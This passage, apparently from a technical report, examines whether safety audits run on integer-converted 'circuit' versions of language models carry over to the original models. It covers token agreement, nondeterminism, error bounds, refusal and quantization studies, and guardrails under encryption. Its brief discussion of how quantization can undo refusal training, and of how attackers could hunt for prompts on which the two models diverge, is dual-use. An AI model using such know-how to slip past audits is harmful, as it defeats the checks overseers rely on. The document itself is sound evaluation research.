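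Sable's low agreement therefore results largely from its 8-bit precision, and integer arithmetic does not have to lower agreement this much. The 16-bit versions that Yoon and colleagues simulated had KL divergences of 0.015 or less, and they probably keep the original's greedy token more often than Sable does, though the published comparison covers the top five tokens rather than the first.

### From one token to a whole reply

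An agreement of 86.3% per token sounds high, but a reply contains many tokens. If disagreements were independent, the chance that 20 tokens in a row all match would be

$$0.863^{20} \approx 0.05,$$

and the two models would on average match for about six tokens before the first difference.

Disagreements are not independent, however, because some passages are much easier to predict than others. Suppose the models agree on 97% of tokens in half of all passages and on 75.6% in the other half. The average is still 86.3%, but the chance of 20 matches in a row is 54% in the easy passages and 0.4% in the hard ones, or 27% on average. If easy and hard tokens instead alternate within every passage, the chance is 4.5%. The 5% estimate could therefore be several times too low for a typical short answer.

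The WikiText-2 test is also an uncertain guide to conversations because it gives both models the same Wikipedia text at every position, regardless of which tokens they chose earlier. In a conversation, each model continues from its own output, so one different token can lead to others, and comparing the outputs position by position stops making sense after the first difference. However, a model is probably more certain about text in its own style than about an encyclopedia article, whose next token Qwen2.5-32B fails to predict 38% of the time. The first difference may therefore come later in a conversation than the Wikipedia figures suggest.

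None of FlashProve's 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position, which is consistent with a 6.8% disagreement rate per token. If errors were independent, a 75-token reply would match throughout about once in 200 attempts, so it would not be surprising to find no complete match among 192 replies of that length or longer. Complete matches would be even rarer if the provider had also drawn tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Song also expects ordinary runs to differ from the integer model mainly in long sequences and where the top tokens are nearly tied.

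### How much the original varies from run to run

These figures need a baseline, because the original model can also choose different tokens when it is run again on the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, taking the most likely token at every step, and got 80 different outputs.

The cause is that floating-point arithmetic rounds sums, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 again gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPU programs usually keep their running totals in FP32, where the effect is far smaller, but a tiny difference in a total can still change which BF16 value it finally rounds to. Later layers carry the difference forward, and it changes the output if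 two logits are close enough.

A program that always adds numbers in the same order always gives the same result. On a busy server the order changes, because the server groups requests from different users into batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, splits a long sum into blocks. So the same prompt can get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the service.

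The programmer Simon Willison, summarizing the Thinking Machines Lab post, notes that a typical run of a language model has no step in which the order that parallel threads finish affects a sum. That unpredictable order had been a common explanation for the problem. He also quotes the post's point that servers with ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have the same problem, since their load varies too.

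Other differences come from the type of GPU, the software version and how the work is split across GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues add that when a mixture-of-experts model limits how many tokens each expert can take, other requests in the batch may cause a token to go to a different expert. The model then uses different weights for that token, which can change the result much more than a rounding error.

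Batch-invariant kernels remove the dependence on load by splitting each sum the same way whatever the batch size, so a prompt gives the same logits whether the server handles it alone or with others. Thinking Machines Lab released such kernels for matrix products, attention and RMSNorm, and LMSYS built them into its serving engine, SGLang. The logits are guaranteed to match only for a fixed model, program and type of hardware, since a different type of GPU may add the numbers in a different order. The kernels determine which of the original's many possible outputs the comparison should use, but they don't bring the original closer to the circuit model.

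### Measuring the variation with DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues measured how far honest runs of the same model differ when the hardware or software changes. Their method, DiFR (divergence from reference), works even when a model samples its tokens at random. Most serving software samples by adding a random number $g_i$ to each logit and picking the token with the highest total,

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

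where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the provider and a verifier use the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so any disagreement must come from the logits or from a departure from the agreed procedure.

The verifier feeds the provider's reply through its own copy of the model and calculates each candidate token's total, $z_i$, at each position. The score for a position is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider chose, so it is zero when the provider chose the token with the highest total. If the highest total is 5.40 and the chosen token's total is 5.35, the score is 0.05, which a slight difference in rounding could explain. A wrong seed or a different model produces larger scores. The verifier caps extreme scores and averages the results over many tokens.

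The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with about a million tokens per setup. The honest setups varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the serving software. Provider and verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time.

The next table compares that figure with those for the conversions of Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. The last column assumes that disagreements are independent, so it allows only a rough comparison between rows.

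| Comparison | Source | Token agreement | Chance that 20 tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs on different setups | Karvonen and colleagues | over 98% | over 66% |
| FP8 and BF16 | Solberg | 95.5% | 40% |
| INT8 and BF16 | Solberg | 93.9% | 28% |
| FlashProve and 16-bit | Anthropic, cited by Solberg | 93.2% and 90.6% | 24% and 14% |
| Sable and BF16 | Solberg | 86.3% | 5% |

Ordinary variation between honest runs changes fewer than 2% of tokens. FlashProve's conversion changes at least three times as many, and Sable's at least six times as many. The honest runs sampled chat replies while the conversion tests predicted Wikipedia text, but the two kinds of measurement seem to be on a similar scale. Karvonen and colleagues often found more than 95% agreement when they deliberately introduced minor faults, which is close to Solberg's figures for FP8.

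The line between noise and a different model is partly a choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest setup that used Hugging Face serving software had DiFR scores about as large as those caused by storing the attention keys and values in FP8. Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of their main analysis and write that users must decide whether to accept such differences.

Some of the 85 flips on GSM8K may also have causes other than conversion. Two ordinary BF16 runs would probably disagree on a few problems, but Solberg's comparison doesn't include a second BF16 run to show how many.

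Unlike run-to-run variation, conversion errors can be systematic. A change of batch shifts the logits in no consistent direction, so its effects on a score tend to cancel over many prompts. The circuit model rounds the same way every time it receives the same prompt, so an auditor who reruns it will get the same tokens, however far they are from the original's. Its errors can also share a direction across prompts, as when Sable's version of Qwen3-32B opened hundreds more answers in the conversational style.

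## What can be guaranteed about one model from tests of the other?

Measured agreement between the two models applies only to the texts on which someone has compared them. The auditor with a thousand proven refusals may want to know whether the original model would also refuse a particular prompt, how often it refuses prompts of that kind, or how likely it is to write something harmful when it samples its replies. The auditor can answer each question mathematically, but only if someone first establishes a suitable fact about how the two models differ.

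### When the greedy token must be the same

Suppose every logit of the circuit model is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's logit for the same token. Let $a$ be the circuit model's greedy token, with logit $q_a$, and let $b$ be any other token. In the original model, the logit of $a$ is at least $q_a - \varepsilon$ and the logit of $b$ is at most $q_b + \varepsilon$. The original therefore also chooses $a$ whenever, for every $b$,

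$$q_a - q_b > 2\varepsilon.$$

An auditor who knows $\varepsilon$ can check this using the circuit model's logits alone. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the top two logits are 12.4 and 11.5, the original model must output the same token. If they are 12.4 and 11.9, the original might output a different one.

The condition extends to a whole greedy reply. If both models choose the same first token, they continue from the same text, so the argument applies again to the second token, and so on. But the guarantee covers a 500-token reply only if all 500 margins exceed $2\varepsilon$, and a single near-tie ends the guarantee from that token onward.

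Solberg measured a margin error of about 2 nats for an earlier calibration of Sable, so at least one of the two logits was off by about 1 or more. Any valid $\varepsilon$ for that version is therefore at least about 1, and the condition protects only tokens that are at least roughly seven times as likely as the runner-up.

### Why a worst-case ε is so large

Measuring logit errors on sample prompts gives an $\varepsilon$ for those prompts. Finding a value that holds on every prompt requires calculating how large rounding errors can grow inside the network.

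A function $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if a change in its input never causes a change more than $L$ times as large in its output. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) gives the resulting error for one operation in floating-point arithmetic. If $u$ is the relative rounding error, the computed result $\hat y$ satisfies, apart from terms of order $u^2$,

$$\|\hat y - f(x)\| \le L u \|x\| + u \|f(x)\|.$$

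The first term comes from rounding the input and the second from rounding the result. For a stack of layers, let $e_k$ be the total error after layer $k$ and $r_k$ the new error that the layer adds. Then

$$e_k \le L_k e_{k-1} + r_k,$$

so an early error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers.

A transformer's residual connections make that product grow quickly. Each block adds its output to its input, so a block with constant $L$ can multiply an incoming error by $1 + L$. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with two such blocks each. If every block had a constant of 1, the bound would grow by a factor of $2^{128}$, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Even with a constant of 0.1 per block, the factor would be $1.1^{128}$, about 200,000, and an initial error of 0.001 could become 200 by the end.

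Real transformer blocks are harder to bound because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The larger the query and key vectors, the more a small change in one of them can alter the attention score. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds therefore restrict the size of the inputs. Normalization before each block limits the size of the vectors that reach attention, but RMSNorm can magnify a change in a vector near zero by a factor of around 1,000.

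Training can lower the Lipschitz constants, but this can also reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters, modifying attention and removing layer normalization so that a finite bound existed. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$. Using that bound to guarantee logits within 0.1 would require an input error below $10^{-265}$, which no practical number format provides.

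This bound is probably very loose. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues saw in the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Multiplying the constants assumes that every layer stretches an error as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Finding the true constant is computationally hard.

Analyzing particular inputs can give tighter bounds than covering every possible input. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang et al., 2025) derives a bound on attention's local sensitivity that doesn't depend on the prompt's length and grows with the square of the largest vector's size. An earlier length-independent bound grew exponentially in that square. The paper also shows that softmax can stay accurate on very long prompts. In its example, only about a hundred of a million tokens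 receive appreciable attention, and softmax loses about two decimal digits of accuracy in FP32. But the error bound for the whole network still depends on the size of the weights and on how the running sum grows from layer to layer. The paper describes worst-case bounds as conservative compared with average-case ones.

Interval analysis replaces the single constant with a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. These limits depend on the actual numbers, but they don't include how the numbers are related. If $v$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, simple interval arithmetic puts $v - v$ between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always zero. In a transformer, one vector supplies the queries, keys and values and also passes along the residual connection, so this overestimation happens in every layer.

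Errors also cancel in practice, but a worst-case bound must cover the case where they add up. For a sum with $k$ rounding steps, the worst-case error grows in proportion to $k$. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) also uses a probabilistic bound, which treats the rounding errors as random and grows as $4\sqrt{k}$. For a sum of 5,120 terms, the factors are about 5,119 and 286. For transformers, the measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In Qwen3-8B, BERT-large and an image classifier, the differences stayed mostly between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, with occasional spikes but no steady growth with depth. Yao and colleagues therefore bound each operation separately, and they consider it impractical to carry the bounds through a deep network. Their measurements compare FP32 runs, and a conversion to 8-bit integers would start with far larger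 errors.

### Guaranteed agreement in small classifiers

A direct search can give a much tighter result for a small network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, present CoMPAQt, a system that compares a classifier $N$ with its quantized version $N_q$. For each class $c$, it looks for the largest margin with which $N_q$ can choose $c$ on an input for which $N$ chooses something else:

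$$d_c = \max_x \left[N_q(x)_c - \max_{c' \neq c} N_q(x)_{c'}\right].$$

The threshold $d_c$ is the largest margin by which $N_q$ chooses $c$ over all possible inputs on which $N$ does not. If $N_q$ chooses $c$ by more than $d_c$, $N$ must also choose $c$. Unlike $2\varepsilon$, which it replaces, $d_c$ accounts for how the errors in the scores are related.

CoMPAQt expresses both networks as linear constraints with some binary variables and passes them to an optimization program. The networks use ReLU, which has two straight pieces in floating point but 256 steps after conversion to 8 bits. Encoding the steps exactly takes ten binary variables per neuron, compared with one for an ordinary ReLU. CoMPAQt instead encloses the steps in a narrow band, which takes one or two variables per neuron, and limits how much each neuron can differ from its counterpart in the other network. The band includes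 some values that the real network cannot produce, so the calculated threshold may be higher than necessary but never too low. In one test with a 1.5-hour cap on the main search, the thresholds were about 12 times higher without the bands and limits.

The table shows how often the two versions are guaranteed to agree on the test data and how often they did agree. Agreement on a test input counts as guaranteed if the input's margin exceeds the threshold. The "2 × 50" networks have two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

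| Task | Network | 8-bit, guaranteed | 8-bit, measured | 16-bit, guaranteed | 16-bit, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 × 50 | 64.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| Credit default | 2 × 50 | 80.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 × 50 | 14.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 15.0% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tests of ordinary quantization after training, the guaranteed share averaged 54.7% at 8 bits, 90.4% at 12 bits and 99.2% at 16 bits across all configurations. Such guarantees can be very cautious. The 8-bit digit classifier disagreed with the original on 1.3% of the test images, but CoMPAQt could rule out a disagreement on only 14% of them.

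When a margin is too small, CoMPAQt can rerun the input at 12 bits, then 16, and finally in floating point. It therefore always returns the same class as the original network, while using on average about a quarter of the original's computation for multiplication. A cryptographic audit could also prove doubtful cases at higher precision, but the final rerun would require the floating-point computation that the conversion was supposed to avoid.

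A simulation of an aircraft collision-avoidance system shows why rare disagreements can matter. The system makes one decision per second for 300 seconds, and each decision affects the network's next input. Across 10,000 simulations, flight paths differed from those of the floating-point networks by an average of 4,669 feet with the 16-bit networks and 72,104 feet with the 8-bit networks. CoMPAQt's correction eliminated the difference. A language model can have the same problem because each token it generates becomes part of its input.

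The fully connected digit classifier has about 42,000 weights, while Qwen2.5-32B has about 32 billion. CoMPAQt's published experiments also include no softmax, attention or RMSNorm, and the system treats the floating-point network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The quantized network also keeps its sums and biases in floating point, so the result does not cover even a small complete circuit model.

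### How far two rates can differ

An auditor often needs only the rate of a behaviour, such as how often a model complies with a dangerous request. For that, the inner workings of the two models don't matter. Give both models the same prompt and let a fixed judge mark each reply 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. Call the marks $J$ for the original and $J_Q$ for the circuit model. Their average difference is the difference between the two rates, so

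$$|\Pr(J=1) - \Pr(J_Q=1)| = |\mathbb{E}[J - J_Q]| \le \mathbb{E}|J - J_Q| = \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of prompts on which the marks differ. If the circuit model refuses 99% of a set of prompts and the verdicts differ on 2%, the original refuses at least 97%. The real difference is often smaller, because changes in opposite directions cancel, as most of Sable's did on GSM8K.

The bound's usefulness depends largely on the choice of verdict. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that greedy outputs in BF16 matched those in FP32 for 42% of sequences with TinyLlama-1.1B and 23% with Qwen2.5-3B. If the judge tested whether the texts were identical, $\eta$ would be 58% and 77%, and the bound would be almost useless. A judge that checks only for a refusal would give the same verdict despite most changes of wording.

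Random sampling can also inflate $\eta$. Two identical models that each refuse 90% of the time, sampled independently, would get different verdicts on 18% of prompts. Using the same random seed for both should remove much of this noise. The bound also extends to the served system. If the circuit model and the original get different verdicts on a share $\eta_1$ of prompts, and the original and the served system do so on a share $\eta_2$, then the rates of the circuit model and the served system differ by at most $\eta_1 + \eta_2$.

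Nobody can run every prompt, so $\eta$ has to come from a sample. Suppose the two models get the same verdict on all of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. If the true disagreement rate were $\eta$, the chance of this would be $(1-\eta)^{3000}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$\eta = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

With 95% confidence, the two rates therefore differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Three disagreements in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.26 points.

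This is a strong result for a common behaviour. If a model does something 10% of the time, testing that model alone on 3,000 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way, which is ten times the limit on the difference between the two models. Someone who has measured the circuit model's rate on a very large sample can therefore use it as an estimate of the original's rate with little added error.

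Rare behaviours are another matter. Suppose the original gives dangerous help on 1 prompt in 10,000 and the circuit model never does. The chance that 3,000 pairs contain no such prompt is

$$0.9999^{3000} \approx 74\%.$$

The test would find no difference three times out of four. Its upper limit of 0.1% is ten times the true rate. A service that answers a million such prompts a day would give dangerous help about 100 times a day, but the test result would be consistent with up to 1,000. Ruling out a difference of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pairs without a disagreement. Running those pairs also tests the original directly on 30,000 prompts, so the comparison adds little for a behaviour this rare.

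*The Integer Alibi* (2026), which compares GPU programs for 8-bit models, reports no visible differences in 200,000 samples of one arithmetic step, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5 in 100,000 on the rate of differences. Small matrix products showed no differences either, but each was tested on only about 2,000 output values. Since the differences found elsewhere occurred at about 5 per million, the paper does not count this smaller test as evidence of agreement. Similarly, Song reports no violations of calculated error limits in 249,384 checks on ordinary floating-point runs, and adds that such a result "cannot verify a universal statement".

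The same calculation applies to a measured $\varepsilon$. If the largest logit error over 3,000 random prompts is 0.3, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of prompts from the same source have a larger error. The margin condition still works for prompts with errors of at most 0.3, but nobody knows in advance which prompts those are.

### What KL divergence implies for sampled text

When a model samples its tokens, the auditor may want the probability that a reply contains a certain kind of content. KL divergence gives a bound that covers every such event at once. For the original's distribution $P$ over complete replies and the circuit model's distribution $Q$,

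$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right].$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the KL divergence for a reply of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

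An average of 0.001 nats per token over 500 tokens therefore adds up to 0.5 nats.

Now take any event, such as "the reply contains working instructions for a weapon", with probability $p$ under the original and $q$ under the circuit model. Reducing each reply to a yes or no can't increase the KL divergence, so

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

The left-hand side is at least $2(p-q)^2$. To see this, subtract $2(p-q)^2$ from it and differentiate with respect to $q$, which gives

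$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\right).$$

Because $q(1-q)$ is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The expression falls until $q = p$, where it is zero, and then rises, so it can't be negative. Pinsker's inequality follows:

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

For a divergence of 0.5 nats, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. If the circuit model writes such instructions in 1% of its replies, Pinsker's inequality limits the original's rate only to 51%. The yes-or-no formula gives a tighter limit for rare events, in this case about 22%. If the circuit model's rate is 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives a limit of about 8.6%, which is still hundreds of times the measured rate. For Pinsker's inequality to keep the difference within one percentage point over 500 tokens, the average divergence must be at most 0.0000004 nats per token.

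The most accurate conversions are far from that. For the 16-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B with repaired tables, Yoon and colleagues measured 0.0041 nats per token on WikiText-2. At that rate, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference to ten percentage points for only about the first five tokens, and after about 490 tokens the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Even these token counts are not guaranteed, because the calculation requires an average over texts written by the original model, and the measurement used Wikipedia articles.

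The bound is loose for most replies, because much of the divergence comes from small changes in wording unrelated to the event. But in a refusal test, the compliance rate can change a lot even when the average divergence is small. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and the two models are identical after it. If the original complies 22% of the time and the circuit model 1%, that token contributes about 0.5 nats and the other 499 contribute none, so the average is only 0.001 nats per token. An auditor who reports the largest divergence at any position, or checks the opening tokens separately, would notice the difference.

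These figures also hold only if the models sample from the same distributions used to compute the divergence, so they do not apply at a lower temperature or under greedy decoding.

### Prompts that an attacker chooses

The limits on rates and on sampled text hold on average over the prompts tested. Suppose the circuit model refuses a certain kind of prompt that the original does not, and such prompts make up one in a million of those that ordinary users send. A sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss them. An attacker who knows the right wording can send only those prompts, and then the verdicts differ every time. The 0.1% limit can still be correct, because it applies to the prompts ordinary users send and not to the attacker's.

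An attacker could also search for such prompts systematically. *Induced Numerical Instability* treats finding inputs that maximize a model's total rounding error as an optimization problem. Large rounding errors don't necessarily turn a refusal into compliance, but they make near-ties easier to overturn. With access to both models, an attacker could search directly for prompts where the circuit model refuses and the original complies.

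If the test set mixes known attacks with ordinary prompts, and the developer fixes the conversion before learning which prompts the auditor will draw, the limits apply to that mixture but not to attacks invented later. The margin condition would also cover new attacks if $\varepsilon$ held for every input. CoMPAQt's thresholds do hold for every input, but only for classifiers far smaller than language models.

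## Do safety findings survive the conversion?

Nobody can yet calculate a useful worst-case bound for a large language model, so auditors have to rely mostly on evidence to judge whether a safety finding about the circuit model also holds for the original. How much evidence they need depends on what the finding claims.

### What each kind of finding implies

If the circuit model answers one of the auditor's thousand prompts with working instructions for a weapon, the proof makes it certain that the circuit model wrote them. The original would probably write them too, although a near-tie between candidate words early in the response may have led the two models to different answers. The developer can easily check by running that one prompt on the original, and has a strong reason to do so if it disputes the finding.

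A clean result is harder to transfer to the original model. If the circuit model refuses all of 1,000 prompts, its compliance rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. To bound the original's rate, the auditor has to add the share of prompts on which the original complies but the circuit model refuses. If that share could be as high as 2%, the original could comply with up to about 2.3% of prompts. Proving 10,000 refusals would lower the 0.3% but not the 2%.

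A converted model can pass a safety test because the conversion broke it. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Yoon and colleagues ruined with 16-bit tables could hardly have written a coherent sentence, so it could hardly have written instructions for a weapon either. A judge that looks for harmful content would have passed every reply. A refusal test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the circuit model also answers harmless requests about as well as the original.

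A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack, so a low score is reassuring. Conversion usually removes some ability, so the circuit model's score is best read as a rough minimum for the original's score, and the shortfall can be much larger on long tasks than on exam questions. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each step fails independently, and the model can't recover from a mistake. If the original gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the task in 55% of attempts. A circuit model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes it in only 29%. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the audit would report a score below the threshold even though the original is above it. The score also falls if conversion makes the model refuse more questions that it could have answered. High scores need less caution, because rounding errors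 are very unlikely to give a model new abilities.

Conversion can change a fairness gap between groups without much effect on the overall score. Suppose a face classifier is right 90% of the time for every age group. If conversion lowers accuracy by 1 point in a group that makes up nine tenths of the test set and by 10 points in the rest, overall accuracy falls by 1.9 points, but the gap grows from 0 to 9, and the circuit model looks less fair than the original. Conversion could also add errors in the group that had been doing better and hide a gap that the original has, so the size of the gap in one model doesn't limit its size in the other.

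A membership score estimates whether a text was in the training data. The final yes-or-no decision usually depends on whether the score passes a threshold, so a small error in the score can change the decision only for texts that score near the threshold.

### Safety tests under secure computation and encryption

Published tests of zero-knowledge systems for language models don't seem to include refusals or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The closest results come from secure computation and homomorphic encryption.

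In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ten chat models with seven ways of approximating their activations. Four (Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and NEXUS) come from private inference, and the others drop small activations or round activations to 8 or 4 bits. The weights stayed at full precision. Safety fell consistently across the ten models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. In the paper's main example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from answering 1 request (0.19%) to answering 360 (69.23%), with almost no loss of usefulness.

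Zhang and colleagues report that figure for activation approximations as a class, so it can't be attributed to any one protocol. BOLT's approximations hardly changed BERT's test scores, so they seem unlikely to undo a model's safety training, and a coarser approximation seems a more likely cause. Still, the models lost their safety before they lost their usefulness, so checking a conversion only on test scores could miss the loss of safety.

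Nearly all the damage came from approximations in the first few layers. Harmful prompts produce activations that lie close together, and Zhang and colleagues found that approximation errors push some of these activations into the region for harmless prompts, which makes the model more likely to answer. If the same holds for circuit models, a converter could preserve refusals by using extra precision in the early layers. Zhang and colleagues propose safety training before release that makes a model tolerate activation errors.

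More reassuring evidence concerns guardrails, which are separate checks that block jailbreaks. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran three of them under CKKS alongside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard is a language model that classifies the prompt, JBShield examines the chat model's activations, and GradSafe examines its gradients. The encrypted guardrails closely reproduced the decisions of the ordinary ones. Each guardrail compares a score $p$ with a threshold $\delta$. Under CKKS the server approximates that comparison by calculating

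$$g = \frac{1 + \mathrm{sgn}_{\mathrm{poly}}(p - \delta)}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}_{\mathrm{poly}}$ is a polynomial that approximates the sign function. A $g$ near 1 lets the reply through and a $g$ near 0 replaces it with a refusal. Only scores very close to the threshold give a value in between, so a clear verdict survives the approximation. The result says less about the text that an encrypted chat model would write, since writing involves hundreds of choices, many of them close.

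Even a tiny error in $g$ can be a security problem. If $g$ is 0.01 instead of 0, the decrypted refusal still contains a 1% trace of the blocked reply, and a user could recover the reply's tokens from it. Min and colleagues add random noise to hide the trace.

*Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) directly compares fairness before and after conversion, though for a small image classifier, ResNet18 on the UTKFace collection of face photographs. ReLUs require comparisons, which are slow in private inference, so developers replace many of them with linear functions. Accuracy for the largest age group hardly changed, but smaller groups lost considerably more, and their losses grew as more ReLUs were replaced. An auditor who tested only the converted classifier would have attributed the accuracy gap to the original, even though the conversion created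 at least part of it.

### A membership test inside a proof

Yoon and colleagues work through one audit statistic in detail, Min-K% probability, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. It computes the model's log-probability for each token in the text and averages the lowest K%. A text that the model trained on tends to have fewer tokens with very low probabilities, so an average above a calibrated threshold suggests that the text was in the training data.

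In their protocol, the prover looks up each logarithm in a table, supplies a sorted copy of the results, and shows that the copy is in order and has the same entries as the original list. The prover then adds up the values for the least likely tokens and compares the sum with the threshold. The verifier learns only the decision. Proving these steps took about 3 seconds for texts of 64 to 4,096 tokens. A general-purpose system that proves ordinary programs took 26 to 33 seconds for the same test in fixed-point numbers, and 25 to 91 seconds in FP32. None of these times includes proving the run of the language model that supplies the probabilities.

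Yoon and colleagues checked fidelity by comparing which positions fell among the least likely 20% in the circuit model and in the BF16 original, using 8,192 positions from each of two text collections.

| Weights and activations | Share of the least likely positions in common, across five models |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 97.0% to 98.5% |
| 12-bit | 73% to 95% |

They conclude from the 16-bit figures that the proof covers a decision over nearly the same tokens the original would select. But they don't compare the scores or the decisions. Two models can select the same tokens but give them different probabilities, which may change the verdict on a text near the threshold.

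How the protocol stores probabilities may matter more than which positions it selects. It rounds each probability to a whole number of 65,536ths, with a minimum of one. A token with a probability of one in a million therefore counts as one in 65,536, and its log-probability is −11.1 instead of −13.8. The test averages the log-probabilities of these unlikely tokens. If the average covers 5 tokens with a probability of one in a million and 15 with a probability of one in a thousand, the true average is −8.63, but the protocol computes about −7.95, so the text looks more like training data than it should. Calibrating the threshold with the same rounding would remove part of this error.

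Because the score stays secret, the auditor can't tell whether a text passed narrowly. The prover could show that the score clears the threshold by an agreed margin, which would only require moving the threshold.

### Refusals before and after ordinary quantization

Without refusal tests on circuit models, the best substitute is research on ordinary quantization, which rounds a chat model's weights to save memory. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the other, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. A judge model decided whether each reply complied with the prompt. The table gives the change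 in compliance rate, in percentage points.

| Model | 8-bit, supplied opening | Verdicts changed at 8 bits | 4-bit, supplied opening | 4-bit, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | 9.6% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 10.1% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | 3.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. The 8-bit versions gave a different verdict from the originals on 3% to 10% of the requests, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. An 8-bit version is therefore a much better guide to the original's overall rate than to the original's verdict on any one prompt.

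Kaya's results also show how often a failure or a refusal in the 4-bit version would have held for the original. The 4-bit Llama complied with 139 of the jailbreak prompts, and the original had complied with 126 of those, or 91%. The original had also complied with 54 of the 261 prompts that the 4-bit version did not comply with, about one in five. An auditor of the 4-bit version would have found mostly failures that the original shared, but would have missed many others. The pattern was reversed for Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening. The 4-bit version complied with 136 requests, and the original had complied with only half of those. The original had complied with 8% of the requests that the 4-bit version did not comply with.

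The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. To test whether any error of the same size would have had this effect, Kaya added artificial errors to the original weights. Shuffled and random errors moved the compliance rate by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. The real rounding error, applied at half, full and double strength, changed compliance roughly in proportion, and reversing its sign tended to reverse the effect. At half strength, the likelihood Llama assigned to reference text barely changed, but its compliance fell by 5.8 points.

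The direction of a shift therefore depends on the particular rounding, and a different converter can produce a different shift. AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to set its rounding, reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. Converting the models to llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither one.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, the model's refusal rate on directly harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while a measure of text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original's. The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B after GPTQ, another 4-bit method that uses sample text. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions were among the nine. The judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all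 sixteen llama.cpp versions at 5, 6 or 8 bits.

Kaya and Kadadekar found that GPTQ had opposite effects on Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's test, the model's refusal rate fell by 21 points, while in Kaya's, its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5 points. The two tests used different prompts and different rounding software. Evidently, the quantization method and bit width alone don't determine how refusals change. At 8 bits, though, both studies found little net change.

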